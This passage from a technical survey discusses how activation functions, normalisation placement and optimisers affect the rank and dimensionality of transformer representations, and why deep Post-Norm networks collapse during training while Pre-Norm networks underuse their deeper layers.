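| Layers | Mean subtracted after ReLU | Mean kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

ReLU drives the inputs apart if its mean is removed and draws them together otherwise. The theorem of Joudaki and colleagues does not carry over directly to transformers, because a standard Pre-Norm block normalises before the first weight matrix and RMSNorm does not subtract a mean.

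Centring before the activation can have a very different result. Nachum and colleagues subtracted each unit's mean over the batch and then applied ReLU, without rescaling. After enough layers, all the inputs but one gathered in a single cluster, and the remaining input moved far away at a right angle to the rest. With full batch normalisation, which also rescales each unit, the typical angle between inputs after 30 layers was about 75°, compared with 60° without centring.

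### The direction that all inputs share

ReLU never gives a negative output, so after it every vector has a component along the direction in which all entries are equal. For standard normal inputs, the share of the squared length that belongs to the mean is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. ReLU has a mean of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$ and a mean square of $1/2$, which gives $c = 1/\pi \approx 0.32$. This is also the cosine similarity that two perpendicular inputs acquire in one wide random layer.

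In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025) show that this shared component caps the stable rank. The direction of the mean holds at least a share $c$ of the total squared length, and the largest direction holds at least as much, so the stable rank is at most $1/c$. For ReLU, they prove that this limit holds, up to sampling error, for normally distributed inputs with any fixed weights and for any fixed inputs with random weights. Making the layer wider does not raise the limit.

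Everett measured the stable rank in random layers of width 256 and found values within 6% of the limit for every activation with a non-zero mean.

| Activation | Share $c$ | Limit $1/c$ | Measured stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.637 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| ReLU | 0.318 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| GELU | 0.187 | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| SiLU | 0.120 | 8.33 | 7.86 |
| tanh | 0 | None | 50.66 |

These low values are compatible with the rank-gain theorem, which excludes the mean by assumption. With 256 independent ReLU units, the mean holds about a third of the squared length, and the rest is spread evenly over all directions. The stable rank is 3.1, while the effective rank from eigenvalues is about 81. Subtracting the mean raises both to 256. A stable rank of 3 after ReLU is therefore a poor guide to how many directions distinguish one input from another.

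The shared direction still affects training, because plain gradient descent needs steps small enough for the largest direction, which slows learning along all the others. Spectral optimisers such as Muon make each update about equally large in all of its directions, and Davis and Drusvyatskiy argue that they help most when the activations entering a weight matrix have low stable rank. In their regression experiment, the spectral method was much faster than plain gradient descent with random ReLU features but slower with SwiGLU features. The second projection in SwiGLU is positive as often as negative, so the mean output is close to zero at initialisation and the stable rank grows with the width.

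### What the second weight matrix does

In a deep network with skip connections, the means of successive blocks can add up. Everett tested this in Pre-Norm networks whose blocks had only one weight matrix, so that the activation's output went straight into the residual stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sigma\big(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

Every block then adds a positive amount, on average, to every entry of the stream. The rest of each block's mean depends on its random weights and is unrelated to that of other blocks. In a deep network, the correlation between the mean outputs of any two blocks should therefore equal $c$. Everett measured correlations of 0.320 for ReLU and 0.188 for GELU, almost exactly as predicted. The correlation was the same for neighbouring blocks and blocks hundreds of layers apart.

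Since the shared parts all point the same way, the mean of the stream grows in proportion to depth. In a ReLU network with 512 blocks and a width of 256, a single direction eventually held essentially all of the squared length, and the effective rank of the representation matrix fell to about two. At every width from 128 to 1,024, the effective rank fell below 5% of the width within 128 blocks.

A second matrix after the activation, $W_{\text{down}}$, prevents this. It maps the all-equal direction to a different random direction in each block, so the means add up like a random walk and their sum grows only with the square root of depth. With two matrices per block, the largest direction held 70% of the squared length after 512 blocks. The other 30% was spread over many directions, which kept the effective rank near half the width.

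In the single-matrix network, normalisation could replace the second matrix only if it subtracted the mean after the activation, which kept the effective rank at 75% of the width after 512 blocks. Using LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm before the block slowed the collapse but still left the effective rank at 8%, because the activation creates a new mean each time. RMSNorm after the activation made no difference, since it rescales the mean along with everything else.

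### How wide the block has to be

The second matrix protects the representation, but the activation still removes directions from the block's Jacobian, $W_{\text{down}}\,D\,W_{\text{up}}$. For ReLU, about half the slopes on the diagonal of $D$ are zero, and each zero removes one row of $W_{\text{up}}$. With a model width of 512 and no expansion, about 256 rows remain, so the Jacobian has a rank of about 256. With an expanded width of 1,024, about 512 rows remain, just enough to span the original space.

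In general, let $m$ be the expanded width, $d$ the model width and $p$ the share of rows that survive. Everett's condition for full rank at initialisation is

$$\frac{m}{d} \ge \frac{1}{p}.$$

For smooth activations, Everett takes $p$ to be the average squared slope, which is 0.46 for GELU and 0.38 for SiLU. The required expansion is then 2× for ReLU, about 2.2× for GELU and about 2.6× for SiLU.

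Only the ReLU figure is a true threshold for exact rank. The slopes of GELU and SiLU are zero only at isolated points, so these functions weaken directions without deleting them. With random weights, they give full exact rank even without expansion. The GELU and SiLU figures mark roughly where the smallest singular values of $D\,W_{\text{up}}$ should move away from zero. At small expansions, GELU and SiLU kept a higher effective rank than ReLU. Everett leaves open the question of gated blocks such as SwiGLU.

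The usual fourfold expansion leaves a margin above the ReLU threshold, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of the surviving rows is unbounded. That ratio falls to 5.8 at a fourfold expansion and 3.0 at an eightfold one. The full Jacobian remains poorly conditioned at any expansion because $W_{\text{down}}$ still contracts the result, but its effective rank rises with expansion, reaching about 80% of the model width at the largest expansions tested.

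The absolute value function shows the difference between the two kinds of rank most clearly. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it removes nothing from the Jacobian and needs no expansion. Yet it has the largest shared mean in the table above and the lowest stable rank, because the shared direction depends on the activation's average output rather than its slopes.

### Networks that train from a collapsed start

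Everett also trained the single-matrix and two-matrix ReLU networks on CIFAR-10. Without normalisation, the single-matrix networks failed by a depth of about 50 blocks and the two-matrix networks by about 100. The residual stream grew tenfold every six blocks in the single-matrix networks and every eleven or twelve in the two-matrix networks, so it reached any given size at about half the depth in the single-matrix networks. This growth, rather than rank collapse, may explain the failures.

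Everett added RMSNorm before each block to separate the two explanations, because it controls the size of the stream but does not prevent its rank from collapsing. Both designs then trained, and their best accuracies were within one percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000. The single-matrix networks reached these accuracies even though their representations had started with an effective rank of about two, so the size of the stream, rather than its rank, had caused the earlier failures.

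This collapse differs from the one in the Post-Norm networks that failed when their Jacobian lost nearly all its rank. A large vector shared by all inputs preserves the differences between them, and the backward pass does not collapse. When Everett sent random gradients back through the single-matrix network at initialisation, they kept about 90% of their possible effective rank. The collapse might still hurt performance on a harder task than CIFAR-10.

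Nachum and colleagues found something similar when they reran an experiment that had seemed to show that networks need high-rank representations from the start. In the original experiment, a ReLU network without batch normalisation had low rank and trained poorly. Nachum and colleagues changed only the scale of the initial weights, which had been too small, and the network reached high training accuracy despite starting with low rank.

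## What do GELU and ReLU do to dimensionality in trained feed-forward layers?

The rank-gain theorem predicts almost the same rise in participation ratio for GELU and ReLU, but it assumes normally distributed inputs of equal variance, and training may not preserve either property. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen tracked both functions while training complete language models. Both activations raised the participation ratio. The two functions differed modestly in ordinary networks but sharply in networks without LayerNorm.

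### What NerVE measures

At regular intervals during training, NerVE records the output of each feed-forward block's $W_{\text{up}}$, just before the activation, and the input to its $W_{\text{down}}$, just after the activation. Each recording is a matrix with one row per token and one column per hidden unit, so its width is the block's expanded width, which is 3,072 in the standard GPT-2 model. NerVE subtracts the mean row from each matrix and compares the two covariance spectra. Both matrices come from the same tokens, so a difference between the spectra can't come from a difference in the text.

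In a gated block, the first matrix contains $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ and the second contains $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x$, so a rise in dimensionality between them may come partly from the multiplication rather than the activation. All the LLaMA-style models in the study, which have 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, use gated blocks. The direct comparison of GELU with ReLU therefore comes mainly from a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters. Jha and Reagen trained it on 2.1 billion tokens of Python code from the CodeParrot dataset, in sequences of 128 tokens.

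Computing the full spectra took 14 seconds each time, or 1.3% of the training time when repeated every 1,000 steps. When Jha and Reagen used only some of the tokens, the participation ratio after the activation was off by 10% with a tenth of the tokens and by 30% with half of them. The error didn't shrink with the larger sample, which suggests that the ratio also fluctuates for reasons other than sample size, so small differences in it deserve caution.

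### The rise across the activation

Before the activation, a few directions held most of the variance. Throughout training, spectral entropy and participation ratio were higher after the activation than before it, and eigenvalue early enrichment was lower. The measures settled early with ReLU but rose more gradually with GELU, which ended with a higher participation ratio.

The GELU model also predicted code slightly better, with a perplexity of 2.714 compared with 2.774 for ReLU. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a value of 2.7 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Jha and Reagen suggest that GELU's smoothness lets the network explore a broader subspace, and they associate this with its lower perplexity. A 2% difference between two models is weak evidence for that link.

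NerVE calls the rise "variance reinjection", which can also mislead. All four of its measures depend only on each direction's share of the variance, so they can't show whether small directions gained variance or large ones lost it. ReLU never increases a unit's variance, because it never moves two values further apart. For a standard normal input, it cuts the variance from 1 to 0.34. The total variance therefore falls across a ReLU layer even when the participation ratio rises.

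Which function gives the higher participation ratio also depends on the architecture. Jha and Reagen repeated the measurements in MLP-Mixer, an image network that replaces attention with a second kind of feed-forward block, which mixes information between image patches. In the blocks that correspond to a transformer's feed-forward blocks, ReLU gave the higher participation ratio, the reverse of the GPT-2 result. According to the paper's text, ReLU in these blocks also gave better accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. In the paper's accuracy table, however, the network with the best score, 67.86%, uses GELU in these blocks and ReLU in the patch-mixing blocks. The text and the table may label two of the configurations differently. The accuracies of all four configurations are within one percentage point of each other.

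Pooling all tokens also hides a large effect of position. When Jha and Reagen split GPT-2's sequences into early, middle and late tokens, the groups had similar participation ratios before the activation, but after GELU, late tokens had roughly twice the participation ratio of early ones, mostly because of the deeper layers. The difference was smaller with ReLU and nearly vanished in models without LayerNorm.

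Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, by contrast, left the overall range of participation ratios much the same, but individual layers changed more. In the GELU and ReLU models, a layer's participation ratio under one type of normalisation explained less than a fifth of the variation under the other.

### Training without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm raised perplexity in both networks, but much more with GELU. Jha and Reagen also trained a version with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. In their version, the network learned the slope.

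| Activation | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 2.714 | 3.223 | 19% |
| ReLU | 2.774 | 2.988 | 8% |
| Leaky ReLU | – | 3.081 | – |

In the first six layers of the GELU model without LayerNorm, the activation barely changed the spectrum. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the spectra before and after the activation was close to zero, which Jha and Reagen call "spectral inertia". Eigenvalue early enrichment after the activation stayed close to 1, so a few directions held nearly all the variance.

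ReLU had the opposite effect. In the first two layers, it raised the participation ratio by a factor of roughly 20 to 300. The participation ratio can't exceed the number of hidden units, so for a 300-fold rise in a layer of 3,072 units, the input must have narrowed to about ten directions or fewer.

One possible explanation for the contrast is the shape of the two functions. ReLU's output scales in proportion to its input, so the scale of the input doesn't affect the shape of the output spectrum. GELU, however, is almost a straight line near zero, where it roughly halves its input (0.1 becomes 0.054 and −0.1 becomes −0.046). For normally distributed inputs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a straight line accounts for about 99% of the variance of GELU's output, compared with 72% for a standard deviation of 1. LayerNorm helps keep the inputs in the range where GELU bends. Without it, small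 inputs would pass through GELU almost linearly, and their spectrum would keep its shape. Testing this explanation would require measuring the size of the inputs in the affected layers.

Attention may also contribute. *ReLU's Revival* (Jha and Reagen, 2024) reports that ReLU had an 8.2% perplexity advantage over GELU in models without LayerNorm. In the GELU model, many early-layer attention heads spread their weight almost evenly over the tokens, a problem Jha and Reagen call entropic overload. *AERO* (2024) compares attention maps for the two activations and finds the same problem with ReLU, but in fewer heads. Nearly even attention makes tokens more alike, so the feed-forward blocks that follow would receive inputs with few strong directions. *NerVE* treats spectral inertia as a consequence of entropic overload. But the two models were designed to differ only in their activation, so the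 activation must also have influenced attention during training.

GELU depended on LayerNorm more than ReLU did in this setting. The best model without LayerNorm still had a higher perplexity than either model with it, so the results don't make ReLU the better choice in general. They also come from one small architecture trained on one dataset of code. Code is unusually predictable, and attention spread evenly over 128 tokens may have different effects from attention spread over thousands.

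### Constraints on the weights

Jha and Reagen next tried to make up for the missing LayerNorm by constraining the feed-forward weights of the leaky ReLU model. Spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, lowered perplexity from 3.081 to 3.000. Weight normalisation, which learns the length and the direction of each weight vector separately, lowered it to 3.041. Hyperspherical normalisation, which keeps weight vectors at unit length, raised it to 3.122. None of the three matched the plain ReLU model without constraints, which had a perplexity of 2.988.

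Hyperspherical normalisation gave the worst perplexity, although its participation ratio was above 600, compared with about 200 for spectral normalisation. Its eigenvalue early enrichment also stayed high. Both measures can be high together because they respond to different parts of the spectrum. If 600 of 3,072 directions share the variance equally and the rest have none, the participation ratio is 600 and early enrichment is 0.80. Both can be much lower when the spectrum has one strong direction and a broad, even tail. In the earlier example with 100 directions, they were 4 and 0.49. Jha and Reagen conclude that a high participation ratio helps only if the spectrum also stays flat through training.

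Weight normalisation had a far larger effect on Post-Norm networks. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style models with 250 million parameters at several feed-forward widths. The table shows the models' perplexities on C4, a dataset of web text.

| Network | Expanded width equal to model width | 2.67 times | 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Norm | 27.1 | 1,428 | 1,431 |
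| Post-Norm with weight normalisation | 28.9 | 25.1 | 24.3 |
| Pre-Norm | 26.7 | 24.5 | 23.3 |

In the two Post-Norm networks that failed to train, one or two directions held most of the variance. Weight normalisation kept hundreds of directions active and made these networks trainable, but ordinary Pre-Norm networks still performed better at every width. In the narrowest Post-Norm network, which had trained normally, weight normalisation made perplexity worse.

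### How the optimiser changes the activation's role

The optimiser affects how many directions reach the activation. Jha and Reagen compared AdamW, Muon and Dion on GPT-2 models with 160 and 350 million parameters, trained on FineWeb, another dataset of web text. AdamW is a variant of Adam and a standard choice for language models. Muon is a spectral optimiser, and Dion uses a related method designed for distributed training.

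Under AdamW, the spectrum before the activation collapsed in the early layers. The activation then raised the participation ratio by a large factor, but it remained lower than under Muon or Dion in the early and middle layers. Under Muon, the spectrum was already broad before the activation, and the activation changed it much less. Jha and Reagen call the activation's role "repair" under AdamW and "refinement" under Muon.

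A large gain across the activation is therefore not a sign of a healthy layer. A rise from 5 directions to 100 is a twentyfold gain, while a rise from 400 to 600 is a gain of only 50%, yet the second layer ends with six times as many directions. (These numbers are illustrative.)

In the 350-million-parameter model, Muon reached a perplexity of 25.7, Dion 27.7 and AdamW 33.2. The order was the same in the smaller model at two sequence lengths. This order matched that of the participation ratios after the activation in the middle layers, but not in the early layers, where Dion's ratio was especially high. But the optimiser changes every weight matrix in the network, so the comparison can't show that broader feed-forward spectra caused the improvement.

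Davis and Drusvyatskiy cite an experiment that isolates part of the effect in a language model with 160 million parameters, using the loss after 10,000 training steps. Switching only $W_{\text{down}}$ from Adam to Muon gave about 62% of the improvement from switching all attention and feed-forward weights when the feed-forward blocks were ordinary, and about 27% when they were gated. Davis and Drusvyatskiy suggest that gated activations have a smaller shared mean, so $W_{\text{down}}$ gains less from Muon.

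Davis and Drusvyatskiy also logged the vectors after the activation in a small GPT-style model trained with Muon. The stable rank stayed very low throughout training, compared with a possible maximum of 3,072. This is compatible with the broad spectra in *NerVE* because they kept the vectors' shared mean, which limits stable rank.

Participation ratios also rose across the activation with two other optimisers. In GPT-2, Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, gave higher participation ratios after the activation than AdamW did. In MLP-Mixer, plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum gave higher ratios than Adam and slightly better accuracy (68.1% compared with 67.0%).

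### Do wider blocks use more dimensions?

In *Spectral Scaling Laws*, Jha and Reagen trained Pre-Norm models of three sizes with eight feed-forward widths each, from one to eight times the model width. They measured dimensionality after the activation and fitted a power law,

$$\text{dimensions used} \propto D^{\beta},$$

where $D$ is the expanded width. An exponent $\beta$ of 1 means that the block uses a constant share of its width, and an exponent of 0 means that extra width adds nothing. The effective rank here comes from eigenvalues. The three figures in each middle column are for expansions of one, four and eight times.

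| Model size | Participation ratio | Effective rank | $\beta$, participation ratio | $\beta$, effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 11, 13, 46 | 112, 338, 975 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.88 ± 0.49 |
| 130 million | 14, 25, 53 | 135, 582, 1,257 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 1.07 ± 0.29 |
| 250 million | 20, 29, 80 | 221, 717, 1,777 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.87 ± 0.35 |

By these estimates, doubling the width multiplies the effective rank by about 1.8 to 2.1 but the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5. Jha and Reagen conclude that wider blocks mostly add directions with little variance, while the number of dominant directions levels off early.

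The exponents for participation ratio are very uncertain. For the smallest and largest models, the confidence intervals include both 0 and 1, so these fits alone can't rule out either no growth or growth in proportion to width. The ratio of effective rank to participation ratio is more consistent. At all three model sizes, it was about 10 in the narrowest blocks and 21 to 24 in the widest.

Some of this gap follows from the formulas, since the participation ratio and the effective rank would grow at different rates even if training produced the same kind of spectrum at every width. Jha and Reagen report that LLaMA activations typically follow a power-law spectrum with an exponent between 1.1 and 1.3. If the exponent stays at 1.2 while the number of directions grows from 768 to 3,072, the participation ratio rises only from 13 to 15, but the effective rank rises from 62 to 102.

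Jha and Reagen suggest that expansions beyond about 2.67 to 4 times bring diminishing returns, but perplexity kept improving beyond that range. In the smallest model, it fell from 34.2 at 2.67 times to 31.1 at six times, while the participation ratio dropped from 14 to 11. The wider blocks also have more parameters, so this improvement may not come from the additional low-variance directions. Still, the improvement shows that a flat participation ratio is not enough reason to stop widening a block.

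The effective number of dimensions also varies greatly between models of the same width. Both models here have 3,072 hidden units, but the 130-million-parameter LLaMA-style model had a participation ratio of 25, while the median layer of *NerVE*'s GPT-2 model with GELU had a ratio of about 1,000. They differ in activation, gating and training data, among other things.

### Does the gain reach the residual stream?

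All of these gains are in the wide hidden layer. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ then maps the hidden activations back to the residual stream, which in GPT-2 reduces 3,072 entries to 768. A participation ratio of 1,000 in the hidden layer must therefore fall to 768 or less in the output.

The contraction can also undo a gain in dimensionality without deleting any direction. If it stretches one of 100 directions of equal variance tenfold, the participation ratio falls from 100 to about 4. A low-rank $W_{\text{down}}$ is more restrictive. *HyperMLP* (2026) shows that a matrix of rank $r$ confines every update from the block to the same $r$ directions and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged.

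Adding the update to the residual stream makes the effect on rank even harder to predict. Cirrincione notes that if the stream has rank $a$ and the update has rank $b$, their sum can have any rank from $|a-b|$ to $a+b$, within the limits of the matrix size. Exact rank is very unlikely to fall, but effective rank can fall more easily, for example when a block adds variance mainly along the directions that already have the most.

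For *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million token vectors from each of several places in trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank was about 90% of the model width for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, and about 60% for attention outputs. Effective rank here is computed from singular values, so it could be high even if a single direction held half the variance, as in the earlier worked example.

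A second test in the same study doesn't depend on that formula. The researchers replaced a block's output with a version that kept only its largest directions and measured how much of the model's performance returned. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they had to keep 95% of the feed-forward block's directions to recover 99% of the performance lost by removing its output, but only 39% of the directions for attention. The feed-forward block therefore writes useful information along nearly all directions of the residual stream. This doesn't show that it raises the stream's effective dimensionality, because the stream may already use those directions.

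Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured the effective rank of the residual stream before and after each block in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each measurement covered the tokens of one multiple-choice prompt, with the mean removed, and effective rank was computed from eigenvalues. At the layer where effective rank was lowest, the feed-forward block reduced it by a further 6.6% on average (confidence interval 1.7% to 12.9%), and attention raised it by 5.4% (1.3% to 10.6%). The fall and the rise both appeared in both models on all three question sets, although the confidence intervals were wide.

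Eliasof's result is the opposite of what one would expect if attention always removed dimensions and feed-forward blocks always restored them. It applies to one point in the network and to tokens within single prompts, whereas *NerVE* pools tokens from many texts, so it is compatible with a rise in dimensionality across the activation in the same blocks. It also agrees with the falls across feed-forward blocks that Dovonon and colleagues measured in most of their trained models.

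## Why do some networks collapse during training and fail to recover?

Most trained language models keep their tokens distinct, even though attention pulls the tokens together in every layer. Deep Post-Norm models can stop doing so within a few training steps. In *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, Wang and colleagues trained a 48-layer model with 180 million parameters on C4, raising the learning rate to its maximum during a 2,000-step warm-up. The model trained smoothly for all 40,000 steps when the maximum was 0.0006. When they raised the maximum to 0.0008, the loss and the token similarity in the last layer rose sharply at about step 2,644. Healthy runs can also lose effective rank temporarily early in training, but this model did not recover.

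Wang and colleagues argue that attention makes the tokens similar before training begins, and that once the tokens are nearly identical, the gradient that reaches the early layers is too weak to separate them again.

### How causal attention raises token similarity

With random initial weights, each token spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and the tokens before it. Wang and colleagues averaged the attention matrices of 32 random initialisations and found that they differed from exactly even attention by only 1–3%.

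They then replaced attention with this average and assumed that every pair of tokens has the same correlation. For a sequence of $n$ tokens with similarity $t$, one attention block and its skip connection change the expected similarity by

$$\Delta = \frac{s f_1}{1 + s f_2}, \qquad f_1 = \frac{(1-t)(n-H_n)(nt+1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad f_2 = \frac{(n-H_n)t + H_n - 1}{n-1},$$

where $H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. The quantity $s$, the "amount of attention", is the squared size that the block's output would have if all tokens were identical, divided by the squared size of the residual stream. The change is positive whenever $t$ is below 1.

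In long sequences with $t$ well above $1/n$, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta \approx \frac{s\,t(1-t)}{1+s\,t}.$$

Each layer multiplies $t/(1-t)$, the ratio of shared to unshared squared norm, by $1+s$. Noci and colleagues found the same kind of growth for uniform attention without a causal mask.

The placement of the normalisation determines $s$. In a Post-Norm network, the stream has the same size at every layer, so $s$ is constant, and the initial weights in this experiment make it $1/9$. Over 48 layers, the ratio grows by a factor of $(10/9)^{48} \approx 157$, which would raise a token similarity from 0.1 to 0.95. In a Pre-Norm network, $s$ shrinks as the stream grows, much as the square of the branch-to-skip ratio does. With the same starting point and no feed-forward blocks, the formula gives a final similarity of about 0.73.

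The feed-forward block slightly counteracts attention because SwiGLU weakens the correlation between tokens. Wang and colleagues calculate that one feed-forward block lowers similarity by at most about 0.011, while attention can raise it by up to 0.026. Their measurements in untrained networks matched the predicted direction and rough size of both effects, although the attention curves did not match exactly.

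To test whether averaging causes the rise, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the averaging matrix from the attention matrix, the causal-attention counterpart of the change that Nait Saada and colleagues proposed. According to the theory, removing a share $m$ of the average multiplies $s$ by $(1-m)^2$. Similarity grew less as they removed more, and removing the whole average eliminated most of the growth. Averaging is therefore a main cause of high similarity at initialisation. A network that starts with high similarity can still train, however, since the same model trained well at the lower learning rate.

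### Why training does not separate the tokens again

Since no part of a layer can separate identical tokens, a collapse at one layer persists in every later layer. Training can restore the distinctions only by changing earlier layers, where the tokens still differ, and the gradients for those layers must pass back through the collapsed ones.

In a Post-Norm network, this gradient passes through every normalisation on the way. Let $y$ be the vector just before RMSNorm, and let $b$ be the factor by which a block and its skip connection together change the size of the gradient. In a fully collapsed network, each block and its normalisation multiply the gradient's size by at most

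$$\frac{b\sqrt{d}}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

Wang and colleagues show that training lengthens $y$ once the tokens are identical, which makes this factor smaller. For example, if $y$ has a root mean square of 2.5 and $b$ is 2, the factor is 0.8, and after 40 blocks only about 0.013% of the gradient remains. A Pre-Norm network avoids this shrinking because its skip connections bypass the normalisation.

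In the run that collapsed at step 2,644, $b$ rose during the transition but stayed below 2.5. The vectors before RMSNorm grew faster than $b$, and the factor fell below 1 in most of the layers measured. Within about ten steps, gradients in the early layers shrank by orders of magnitude, while those in later layers changed much less. The factor fell similarly in a second run with a different random seed.

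AdamW divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so small gradients do not always slow learning. But AdamW cannot compensate for a gradient that has practically vanished. In the runs with higher learning rates, some of the gradients passing between blocks fell below $10^{-10}$.

### The loss of a collapsed network

A network whose tokens are all identical can do no better than predict the overall token frequencies. If $p_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the target text, the result is the frequency loss

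$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

For example, if the four targets are "the", "the", "cat" and "sat", the best probabilities are one half for "the" and one quarter each for "cat" and "sat", and the loss is 1.04. Wang and colleagues also prove that a nearly collapsed network's loss cannot be far below this value.

Learning in the collapsed layers also stops at the frequency loss. At each position, the error is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual token. When the predictions equal the token frequencies, these errors add up to zero over all positions. Because every position has the same vector, the weight gradients in a collapsed layer depend only on this sum, so they are zero.

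Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by training without warm-up on the full dataset, on a single batch of 0.5 million tokens, and on a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. In each case, the loss approached the frequency loss of that data. The single-sequence result is especially strong evidence because a model with 180 million parameters has ample capacity to memorise 2,048 tokens. Three runs with warm-up, at maximum learning rates of 0.0012, 0.0015 and 0.0018, also collapsed and then stayed near the frequency loss.

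### The unexplained trigger

Wang and colleagues do not know what causes the sudden jump at a particular step. The gradient factor fell below 1 in most layers only after the transition had begun, so it explains why the collapse lasts but not why it starts.

A higher learning rate makes collapse more likely, but it doesn't determine when collapse happens. At a learning rate of 0.0008, one seed collapsed at about step 2,644 and the other at about step 1,979. The run at 0.0012 lasted longer than either and collapsed around step 3,130. The runs at 0.0015 and 0.0018 collapsed around steps 1,700 and 1,760, before the end of warm-up.

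### The cost of Pre-Norm

Pre-Norm protects the gradient, but the deeper layers in networks that use it often contribute little. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that nearly half the layers in modern language models are less effective than expected. They found this in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families and attribute it to Pre-Norm.

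*Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) best isolates the effect of normalisation, comparing two trained 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied it. In the Pre-Norm model, the deeper layers barely changed the direction of the token vectors, and removing almost any single layer after the first had a negligible effect on accuracy. In the Post-Norm model, the early layers were dispensable instead. At the start of training, gradients were likewise weak in the late layers of the Pre-Norm model and in the early layers of the Post-Norm model.

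Li, Yin and Liu found a similar pattern in two published models. Removing single deep layers from Llama-2-7B, a Pre-Norm model, hardly affected its score on a broad knowledge test. BERT-Large, a Post-Norm model, depended more on its deeper layers, and removing its second or third layer slightly improved its results. The two models also differ in training data and design, so the smaller pair is better evidence about normalisation.

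Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked how far into a network the main computation continues. They studied Qwen-2.5 models, which use Pre-Norm, and defined effective depth in three ways:

- The first measure compares each layer's update with the residual stream. Updates that point against the stream erase features, and updates that point along it strengthen existing ones. Effective depth is the layer where the average changes from erasing to strengthening.
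- The second converts the stream at each layer into a prediction and finds the layer where its divergence from the final prediction falls below half of the maximum.
- The third finds the first layer where more than 30% of the five most likely tokens match those of the final prediction.

The table shows effective depth on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, as a share of all layers. The two smaller models are versions specialised in mathematics.

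| Model | Layers | Update direction | Prediction divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow, so larger models have more underused layers. The first measure mostly supports this, but the other two rise with model size and suggest that the 32-billion-parameter model's prediction is still changing in its last few layers. Neither harder tasks nor training on long chains of reasoning consistently increased effective depth.

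Hu and colleagues caution that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, effective depth by the divergence measure was 0.07 on school mathematics and 0.89 on competition mathematics. The study also has no Post-Norm models for comparison, so it can't show that Pre-Norm causes the underuse.

### How fast the residual stream grows

Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the variance of the residual stream, which they say grows exponentially with depth in Pre-Norm models. However, Everett found that at initialisation the stream's norm grows roughly as the square root of depth, so its variance grows roughly linearly. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derives linear growth.

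The difference depends on how large the block outputs are. With random weights, they are all about the same size. But *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that after $L$ such blocks, the next block's output must be about $\sqrt{L}$ times as long to influence the residual stream effectively. In trained models, block outputs grow with depth, probably through the learned scales of the normalisation before each block.

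If the residual stream starts with a squared length of 1 and each of 64 blocks adds 0.25, the squared length reaches 17. If each block instead adds 25% of the current squared length, it reaches about 1.6 million. Variance grows linearly in a Pre-Norm network before training, and it grows exponentially only if the blocks' outputs grow in proportion to the stream.

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained Pre-Norm models of equal width and found that deeper ones had higher variance in their last layer. It also argues that if variance grows exponentially with depth, very deep layers approach the identity and pass their input on almost unchanged. That conclusion holds only if the blocks' derivatives do not grow along with the residual stream. Larger weights that increase a block's output usually increase its derivative too, so the block can remain as influential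 as before. High variance alone is therefore weak evidence that a layer contributes little, and removing the layer is a better test.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. This slows the growth of the stream but also directly weakens the deeper blocks. In Everett's ReLU networks, the branch-to-skip ratio at the 48th block would be about 0.06 with this scaling, compared with 0.14 in ordinary Pre-Norm, so any benefit would have to come from what the network learns afterwards.

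*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) independently tested LayerNorm Scaling on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and found no discernible improvement in how they used their depth. Computation moved towards the earlier layers instead. Starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training did increase the use of later layers, with or without the scaling.

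### Normalisation and the width of feed-forward blocks

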